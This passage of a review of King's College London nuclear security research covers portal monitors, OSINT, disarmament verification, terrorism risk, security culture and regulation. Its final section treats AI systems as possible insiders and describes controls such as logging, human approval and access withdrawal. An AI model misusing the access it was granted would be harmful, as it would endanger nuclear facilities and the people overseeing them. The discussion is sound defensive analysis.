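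King's College London made the study sound larger by describing a comparison of "thousands" of alarm records. It also quoted Charles Massey of the IAEA, who thought the work had "the potential to revolutionise the practice of radiation detection". The results support a more modest claim, and the IAEA had funded the study and supplied the data.

A later American study, *Operationally Focused Data Analytics for Optimizing Radiation Portal Monitor–Based Nuclear Smuggling Detection* (Kuhn, Peña and colleagues, 2023), combined sensor data with operators' entries from more than 15 seaports, airports and border crossings to find out how well each site was working. This addresses the problem of alarms nobody follows up, but it does not test Hobbs's method of identifying cargo.

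The Berkeley Data Cloud lets researchers compare programs designed to find radioactive sources on city streets. It provides simulated data containing known sources and scores each program on the same test set for detections and false alarms. A similar shared test for port monitors would provide the detection and false-alarm figures that the clustering method lacks.

### Software and analysts in open-source intelligence

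Hobbs had already argued that a person should make the final judgement in another field, open-source intelligence (OSINT), which draws on publicly available information such as news, company records, satellite images and social media. In 2014 Hobbs, Matthew Moran and Salisbury published an edited book, *Open Source Intelligence in the Twenty-First Century*. Eldridge, Hobbs and Moran (2018) then considered how much of the work software should do in *Fusing algorithms and analysts*.

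They called the trend towards automation "both innovative and necessary", since software can gather, filter and link far more data than people can. But they objected to replacing analysts at every stage, from collecting information to interpreting it. They thought this would limit what OSINT could achieve, because a good system should use people and software to make up for each other's weaknesses.

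Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a group of companies is secretly buying parts for a nuclear programme. Software can search 10,000 company records and find that six of the firms share an address. The analyst may know that the address belongs to an accountant who registers hundreds of unrelated businesses, in which case the link means little. The analyst would probably never have found the address without the software, but relying on the software alone might have led to a false accusation.

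The article applies ideas from cognitive engineering, the study of how people think at work and how to design tools that help them. It does not measure analysts' performance, so it can explain why a mixed system might do better but not show that it does.

It also describes the software of 2018. Language models can now both collect material and write the assessment, so the old division, in which software gathers and people interpret, no longer follows from what software can do. Van Puyvelde and Tabárez Rienzi (2025), in *The rise of open-source intelligence*, see the growth of OSINT as an evolution of traditional intelligence practice rather than a revolution. If they are right, the same tasks still have to be done, but machines can now attempt more of them.

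Many OSINT practitioners still worry that language models are unreliable and that analysts will rely on them too much, according to OpenCanada. One practitioner, Ben Arosh, tested the "deep research" function of Google's Gemini by asking it to investigate Arosh. It found both Arosh's intelligence work and an old acting profile, but concluded that they belonged to two people in Toronto with the same name. Gemini therefore found the right information but misinterpreted it, as Eldridge, Hobbs and Moran would have predicted. Arosh took this as a sign that human judgement remains "irreplaceable". But this was a single test of one version of one product, with no comparison of how often human analysts make the same mistake, and newer models may well avoid it.

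AI also makes human analysts' work less reliable. Analysts often verify a video by matching the buildings in it to a real place. The Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions* reports that wholly invented videos that pass this check are not yet a widespread threat, but predicts that they will become one. Altering real footage is already becoming easier, and a familiar landmark can make the altered version more convincing. An analyst who confirms the location may wrongly accept everything else in the video.

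Safeguards specialists are also interested in AI. VCDNP lists its experts' contributions to the IAEA's 2026 Symposium on International Safeguards among its work on AI. This listing is not evidence that a language model can reliably detect undeclared nuclear activity.

The broad advice from 2018, to design the system around both people and software, remains sensible. Whether people should keep the job of interpretation is now an open question, which a trial could settle. Researchers could give past cases with known answers to analysts alone, a language model alone, and analysts using the model, then count the errors. If the model did best alone, the case for pairing it with analysts would have to rest on accountability or protection against manipulation rather than accuracy.

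### Trust between inspectors and hosts

Unlike open-source analysts, inspectors who check the dismantling of a warhead cannot look wherever they like, because the host has to hide the weapon's design, both for its own security and to avoid spreading knowledge of how to build one. In *Trust in Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2018), Hobbs, Wyn Bowen, Hassan Elbahtimy and Moran studied how inspectors cope with this restriction. The book starts from the premise that complete verification is technically impossible, so inspectors always have to judge under some uncertainty.

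The King's researchers distinguish trust, a belief that the other side has good intentions towards you, from confidence, a judgement based on evidence. Their definitions appear in *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a working paper by Norway and the United Kingdom on their joint research into warhead verification. A state may trust its partner yet have little confidence that it would notice if the partner cheated, while two states that distrust each other may both be confident that they would notice cheating.

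The research grew out of difficulties in a 2010 exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, where Norwegians played the inspectors and British staff played the hosts. The hosts were instructed to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering help. They withheld the building plans and described the facility in ambiguous terms. They also could not discuss how the warhead container was made, so the inspectors could not tell how well a seal on it would work. The inspectors left with an incomplete picture of the site and could not identify the routes by which someone might divert material. Afterwards both countries wanted to know what "high confidence" could mean when so much was hidden from inspectors.

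King's helped to design exercises to investigate this and held them at a working nuclear facility in Norway. Six had taken place by April 2015, with students from Egypt, Germany, Russia, South Africa, the UK and the US. In the 2014 exercise, an emergency had interrupted camera surveillance of a store of weapon components. Sahling (2014) explains in *Seminar on disarmament in Oslo* that the students had to establish that nothing illegal had happened during the blackout and that every component was in its place. They made physical checks and negotiated with the site's operators, played by British and Norwegian experts.

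The researchers collected questionnaires, interviews, focus group discussions, observations and comments that participants made during play. *Exploring the Role of Trust in Verifying Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (Allen, Bowen and colleagues, 2016), which Hobbs co-wrote, describes the simulations as tightly controlled to isolate the human factors. The book concludes that trust plays a "subtle but powerful role" and that it would be "reductive, and even dangerous" to treat verification as purely technical (quoted in Brunts's 2020 review).

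The evidence shows that personal relations can influence an inspection, but not how large the effect would be in a real one, because the inspectors were students, they had no country's security to protect, and there were only a few exercises. The book calls for more research on hostile relationships and deception. Brunts expects trust to matter far more between adversaries, but it could matter less if rivals trust each other so little that they insist on evidence for everything. FAS's *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that participants' confidence was easily disrupted in a separate American and British exercise in 2010 and 2011. That supports the King's finding, but the two countries are close allies.

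### Whether better instruments can replace trust

British and Norwegian researchers also built an instrument to reduce the need for trust. Their "information barrier" measures gamma rays from a hidden object and shows only whether the object passes a test agreed by both sides, in this case whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above a set threshold, a sign of weapons-grade material. It does not display the exact ratio, which the host may regard as secret. The researchers tried it on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, improved the analysis, and tested it again on standard samples in 2014.

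An inspector's trust in the host can affect the conclusion even when the instrument is good. Suppose, with invented figures, that the barrier gives the right answer 95% of the time, whether or not the object contains weapons-grade plutonium, and that the object fails the test. An inspector who trusts the host and was 90% sure beforehand that the object was genuine should still think there is a 32% chance that it is. A sceptical inspector who was only 50% sure should now put the chance at 5%. If the object also fails a second, independent test, the chances fall to about 2% and 0.3%. With more evidence, the inspectors' estimates get closer together and the host's reputation matters less.

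This works only if no one has tampered with the instrument, since even repeated passes prove nothing if it is rigged to pass everything. Norway and the United Kingdom therefore designed the barrier together and wrote two versions of its software, one in a high-level programming language and one in low-level code, to learn which would be easier to check. Inspectors would also have to guard the instrument after checking it. A pass confirms only the type of plutonium, not that the object is the warhead the host claims it is. The two governments describe the barrier as a research tool and expect it to be difficult to use in a real inspection.

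Better instruments can thus replace some trust, but inspectors still have to judge the instrument, the object's history and whatever the host has kept hidden. Brunts describes trust as filling the gaps that observation leaves. Norway and the United Kingdom set the stricter standard that a verification system should produce high confidence regardless of how much the parties trust each other. They also warn that inspectors who get to know their hosts may mistake trust in them for confidence in the process. King's College London notes that a party could also manipulate that relationship. Designing to the stricter standard is safer, and the simulations help find where a system fails to meet it.

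### What each kind of study can establish

A port that wanted to adopt the clustering method would need all three kinds of research. A data experiment could measure how often the program confuses fertilizer with ceramics, and other researchers could rerun it on the same records. But the experiment would not show how officers behave when the program's result conflicts with the paperwork.

Expert analysis like that in *Fusing algorithms and analysts* could help divide the work between the program and the officer and identify the mistakes each is likely to make. Its proposals would still need testing. A simulation could show whether officers accept a weak match because they know the shipping company, as an inspector might accept a doubtful explanation from a friendly host. A handful of exercises could reveal this habit, but measuring how often it happens would require records from working ports.

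## Research on security culture, insiders and regulation

Many analysts have estimated the probability of nuclear terrorism, although they have almost no records to work from because no terrorist group has ever detonated a nuclear weapon. In *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, Downes and Hobbs (2017) found that experts' estimates of the chance of an attack in a given year ranged from one in three billion to more than one in two. They argue that such figures are misleading.

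### Why the risk of nuclear terrorism resists numbers

Downes and Hobbs class nuclear terrorism as a "virtual risk", a term they borrow from the risk scholar John Adams for cases where the evidence is too thin for any expert to make a meaningful estimate. Their standard example is an invasion by hostile aliens. By contrast, insurers can estimate a young man's chance of a car accident by counting past accidents. Where there are no past cases to count, an analyst can still express a degree of belief as a probability, using similar events as a guide, but this works only if the events are similar enough.

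They apply this to an influential model by Matthew Bunn, who put the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack at 29% over a decade. One of Bunn's inputs was a 20% chance that a group trying to get nuclear material on the black market would succeed. He based this estimate on the experience of two groups, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, neither of which had succeeded. Bunn acknowledged this limitation.

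The model is an event tree, a method engineers use to study reactor reliability. It breaks an attack into steps and multiplies their probabilities. In an invented example, a group has a 10% chance of stealing material, 50% of smuggling it across a border, 20% of building a bomb and 50% of delivering it. Its chance of a successful attack is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.5%. If a new radiation detector cuts the chance of smuggling to 10%, the total falls to 0.1%, a reduction of four-fifths. But if the group hears about the detector and uses another crossing, where its chance is 40%, the total falls only to 0.4%, a reduction of one-fifth.

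Terrorists have adapted in this way before. Metal detectors at airports reduced hijackings, but groups turned to hostage-taking and assassination, with a similar loss of life. An event tree does not capture this adaptation because experts have to supply the probability of each choice before the calculation starts. Downes and Hobbs object that the model should work out a group's choices itself.

Adaptation alone does not make a risk virtual, however. Ordinary terrorists adapt too, but Downes and Hobbs accept that there is enough data on their attacks for useful forecasts. They also suggest models in which the attacker's chances change with the defender's policy. Nuclear terrorism is harder to forecast because there are no attacks from which to learn how a group would adapt.

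Their conclusion is a little too strong for the highest estimate. If the annual chance of an attack were one in two, the chance of going ten years without one would be 1 in 1,024, so the record is strong evidence against that estimate. But the record is no help in choosing between one in a thousand and one in three billion, which is the disagreement that matters for a budget.

Downes and Hobbs still see a use for models. A group of experts could fill in the same event tree separately and compare their answers. If they agreed about smuggling but differed widely on whether terrorists could build a bomb, researchers would know what to study next. Officials who divide a budget cannot avoid judging likelihoods, and this method at least makes their assumptions explicit. Downes and Hobbs warn that a model can also narrow the discussion to what it includes.

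The article does not discuss AI or other new technology, and its argument applies to them only in part. The technical part of the risk can be measured, but attackers' choices remain as hard to predict as before. Operators can now count drone incidents at nuclear sites, although wartime strikes are little guide to what terrorists will do. Researchers can also test whether an AI model can find a flaw in a plant's software, but not whether a terrorist group would choose to use the model or what the group would try after the plant fixed the flaw.

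### Security culture and how to measure it

In *Exploring the human dimension of nuclear security* (2022), Hobbs and Moran examine security culture, the shared beliefs, attitudes and habits that decide whether people in an organisation take security seriously. They start with three failures. In 1979 a thief took low-enriched uranium from a plant in Wilmington in the United States and tried to use it for extortion. In 1982 the African National Congress, which had earlier obtained stolen site plans, attacked the Koeberg nuclear plant in South Africa. In 2012 intruders broke into Y-12, an American complex that stores highly enriched uranium. All three sites had physical protection. Alvira (2022), in *Re-emphasizing the Human Factor in Nuclear Security*, summarises their argument that an adversary with even basic knowledge of a site's weaknesses may get past such protection if people do not implement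 it carefully.

The nuclear industry began to think about culture because of accidents such as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Khripunov writes in *2012 Nuclear Security Summit in Seoul* that security culture emerged much later than safety culture. The attacks of 11 September 2001 gave it momentum, and the IAEA published a guide in 2008. States do not have to follow the guide, so practice varies.

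Hobbs and Moran draw their theory from management studies, including the work of Edgar Schein, who described three layers of organisational culture: what a visitor can see, the values that leaders profess, and assumptions so familiar that staff no longer notice them. At a nuclear plant, these might be a locked door, a policy of challenging strangers, and a belief that no colleague would ever steal. An employee who trusts everyone will hold the door open, which can make both the lock and the policy ineffective.

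Hobbs and Moran conducted 43 interviews at organisations managed by the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, the public body that cleans up Britain's old nuclear sites. Technical, operational and managerial staff had a much more abstract idea of the threat, especially from insiders, than security staff did. Secrecy about security was another problem, and some leadership practices unintentionally caused security lapses. Hobbs and Moran recommend sharing more information about real incidents and asking employees at every level to help design new security measures.

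Security culture is difficult to measure because its most important layer is the least visible. A questionnaire is easy to repeat, but staff may give the answers they think the policy requires. An interviewer can ask why people break a rule, but 43 interviews cannot represent a whole industry. Employees may also be guarded when the body that oversees their employer is paying for the research. Hobbs and Moran want organisations to use the full range of methods in the IAEA's guidance.

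Behaviour is easier to test. In *Exploring the United Kingdom's Approach to Nuclear Security*, Hobbs (2021) mentions spot checks and monthly attempts to break into computer systems. If staff stopped 60 of 100 testers without a badge one year and 85 the next, their behaviour would have improved. But it would be hard to prove that this had prevented an attack, because attacks are too rare to compare their numbers before and after.

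Much research on security culture examines failures, but *Nuclear Security Culture* (Hobbs, Salisbury and colleagues, 2021) examines successful programmes, mainly in Britain. These had support from senior leaders, training tailored to different occupations, links with existing safety programmes and regular assessment. The list is sensible, but a study of successes cannot establish which features made the difference, because unsuccessful programmes may have had them too.

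### What the culture programme achieved

King's College London credits this research with changes in Britain and abroad. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority sent a restricted version of the findings to 14 companies and subsidiaries, launched new policies and training, and adopted the interview method for future assessments. By the end of 2019, King's had worked with practitioners in more than 20 countries through the Nuclear Security Culture Programme. The British official responsible for international nuclear security wrote that many of the organisations involved had since strengthened their policies and practices. The head of Nigeria's nuclear regulator said King's training had improved the regulator's work.

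The university wrote this account for a national assessment of research, so it had an incentive to present its work favourably. The evidence is mostly letters from organisations that had funded the work or received the training, and the published version omits some details. The letters are good evidence that practitioners valued the programme and used its findings, but they contain no before-and-after measurements of security.

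### Advice about insiders

An insider threat is the risk that someone misuses their authorised access, knowledge or authority. Stewart and Hobbs (2025) examine the large amount of advice available to organisations on this risk in *Systematic analysis of security advice on the topic of insider threats*. Kennedy, in *Managing insider risk 'entities' as the route to security convergence*, cites them for the view that existing methods of managing insider risk are limited and lack transparency. Kennedy also cites other researchers who believe the field relies on custom and has little evidence behind it.

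If that is right, a plant manager told to watch for employees in debt, for example, may not know whether the advice comes from a study of real thefts or from one consultant's hunch. Without knowing which, the manager cannot tell whether following it will help catch thieves or only lead to the harassment of people who are short of money.

### From prescriptive rules to outcomes

Regulators face a similar choice between telling operators what to do and asking them to justify their own decisions. A prescriptive rule lists the measures an operator must install, while an outcome-focused rule states the result the operator must achieve and lets the operator choose how. Hobbs and Parkhouse (2023) trace Britain's move from the first to the second between 2007 and 2022 in *The United Kingdom's Transition from Prescriptive to Outcome-Focused Nuclear Security Regulation*. Tom Parkhouse is a former senior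 inspector at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the British regulator.

In the Stimson Center's *INSF Country Update* (2021), Hobbs explains that the government wanted more efficient regulation as interest in new reactors grew, and security rules that fit better with safety rules, which already set goals. The first attempt, in 2012, included model standards that operators could simply copy, and much of its language still read like orders. In 2017 ONR replaced it with the Security Assessment Principles, which contain no model standards.

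Matthew Sims, who works for ONR, writes in *UK Experiences of Implementing Outcome Focused Security Regulation* (2020) that Britain's 2003 security regulations were not especially prescriptive, but that people applied them prescriptively because of the culture of the time and a shortage of skills. He calls the later transition to outcome-focused regulation, which took more than changing the documents, "extremely challenging".

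An invented example can show the drawbacks of each approach. At one site, sensors on the fence send alarms to a control room. An intruder would need six minutes to get from the fence to the nuclear material, and armed officers need four minutes to intercept, so the guards have two minutes to check the camera picture and decide whether an alarm is real. On windy nights, false alarms pile up and the guards take three minutes. A company then offers AI software that moves the most suspicious pictures to the top of the queue.

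A prescriptive rule might require two guards to view every alarm in the order it arrives. The operator could not use the new queue until the regulator rewrote the rule, so the site would comply but still be too slow on windy nights. But the rule is easy to follow and enforce, because a small site needs no AI experts and an inspector can check the staff rota and the alarm log in a day. It also prevents faulty software from pushing a real intruder to the bottom of the queue.

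An outcome-focused rule might require the operator to stop intruders before they reach the material. The operator could use the software after showing that it helped, perhaps by staging 200 break-ins in different weather. If the guards spotted 196 in time but missed four in which people crawled through heavy rain, the operator might add patrols on wet nights, and the regulator would have to judge whether that was enough. Both would need staff who understood the software, and they would have to repeat the trial when the supplier changed it.

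Such trials are hard to do well. In *Artificial Intelligence for (AI) Nuclear Security* (Baweja, Jain and Evans, 2025), an expert who had tested commercial video software against simulated intrusions warned that comparing products' detection and false-alarm rates requires a careful method. Small sites may struggle to make such comparisons, and ONR has published a separate guide to help them apply its principles.

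Outcome-focused rules need fewer revisions because they are flexible, but they also depend on an up-to-date description of what adversaries can do. British operators plan against an official description. If it omits a new kind of drone, an operator can formally meet the required outcome and still be vulnerable.

Hobbs wrote in 2021 that nobody had yet compared the performance of the two approaches in British nuclear security. Industry opinion was favourable. During the Covid-19 pandemic, when absence in the nuclear sector peaked at just under 20%, operators told Hobbs that they valued the freedom to design measures for their own sites. Their comments are evidence that the system is flexible, but operators were likely to approve of a system that gave them more discretion.

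ONR later hired a consultancy, Templar Executives, to review the principles. ONR (2023) announced that the review was positive about how it had implemented them, but gave no figures on security performance. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) was more critical of British nuclear regulation as a whole, and listed a preference for process over outcome among the main causes of cost and delay. This criticism covers much more than security, but it suggests that officials and operators can keep following procedures after the rules stop requiring them.

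Hobbs and Parkhouse advise other countries to expect a long, gradual transition, because people have to learn new ways of judging risk. Regulators may not have that much time to adapt to AI.

### Whether regulators can keep up with AI

In June 2026 regulators, operators and AI specialists met at VCDNP, the Vienna centre that had published Hobbs and Naser's paper on counterfeits. According to VCDNP's *Managing Cybersecurity for Nuclear Security in the Age of AI* (2026), they feared that regulators were falling behind AI developers and that nuclear security professionals were falling behind their adversaries in using AI. They discussed how to give operators useful guidance without necessarily imposing prescriptive rules for AI.

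This is close to Hobbs's account of the strengths of outcome-focused regulation, which include coping with cyber threats that change quickly. Similarly, the 15 experts from American national laboratories whom Baweja and colleagues consulted preferred methods for evaluating AI systems over detailed requirements. They also wanted AI to support human decisions rather than replace them. The agreement is encouraging, but these views are not fully independent because the groups belong to a small field and the American experts included Christopher Spirito, who co-wrote a chapter of Hobbs's *Handbook*.

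The main difference is urgency. In late 2026 VCDNP launched *Outpacing the AI Cyber Threat*, a report on how nuclear regulation can adapt to rapidly changing AI-enabled attacks. An earlier report by Sarah Case Lackner and the AI safety researcher Zaheed Kara covered the risks that frontier AI (the most capable models) poses to nuclear materials and facilities. A country with outcome-focused rules can immediately ask operators to account for a new AI threat, provided its inspectors understand the answers. A country with prescriptive rules cannot wait ten years to change its whole system, and may do better to issue a few new rules quickly.

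Connected devices are a good candidate for such rules. Participants in a workshop described in VCDNP's *Nuclear Security in a Changing World* (2025) considered what could happen if someone brought a networked device into a nuclear facility, accidentally or deliberately, and how commercially available AI might help an attacker exploit it. A ban on personal devices in the control room is crude, but it is easy to understand and guards can enforce it immediately. The operator could still decide how to monitor the plant's own sensors.

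### AI systems as insiders

Hobbs and Naser worried about a human insider who corrupts an AI system. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *How personnel security can inform the new world of AI insider risk*, argue that an AI system can be an insider too, and that some methods organisations use to manage human insiders will also work on AI. They want AI experts and personnel security specialists to work together, because each group may otherwise assume the other is dealing with the problem.

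The official British definition of an insider covers only people. After interviewing 14 British security practitioners, Kennedy concluded that the usual categories are out of date. If a plant allows an AI agent to read maintenance records and order parts, the agent has the kind of access for which an employee would normally be checked. A security team that thinks of insiders only as people may leave the agent out of its assessment.

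Some controls on human insiders can easily be applied to AI systems. A plant can limit an AI system to the records it needs, log its actions, require a person to approve important ones and withdraw its access as soon as a problem appears. Other controls only work on people. Vetting covers debts, loyalties and past conduct, and colleagues may notice that someone has become angry or withdrawn. Many sites also use a two-person rule, under which nobody can carry out a sensitive task alone. Two copies of the same AI model would not serve the purpose of that rule, because they would probably share the same flaws.

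In October 2026 VCDNP held a workshop on how interactions between people and AI affect insider risk in the nuclear sector. Hobbs and Moran's interviews suggest one reason for concern. If many employees already find it hard to imagine a colleague as a threat, they may find it even harder to suspect software that helps them every day.
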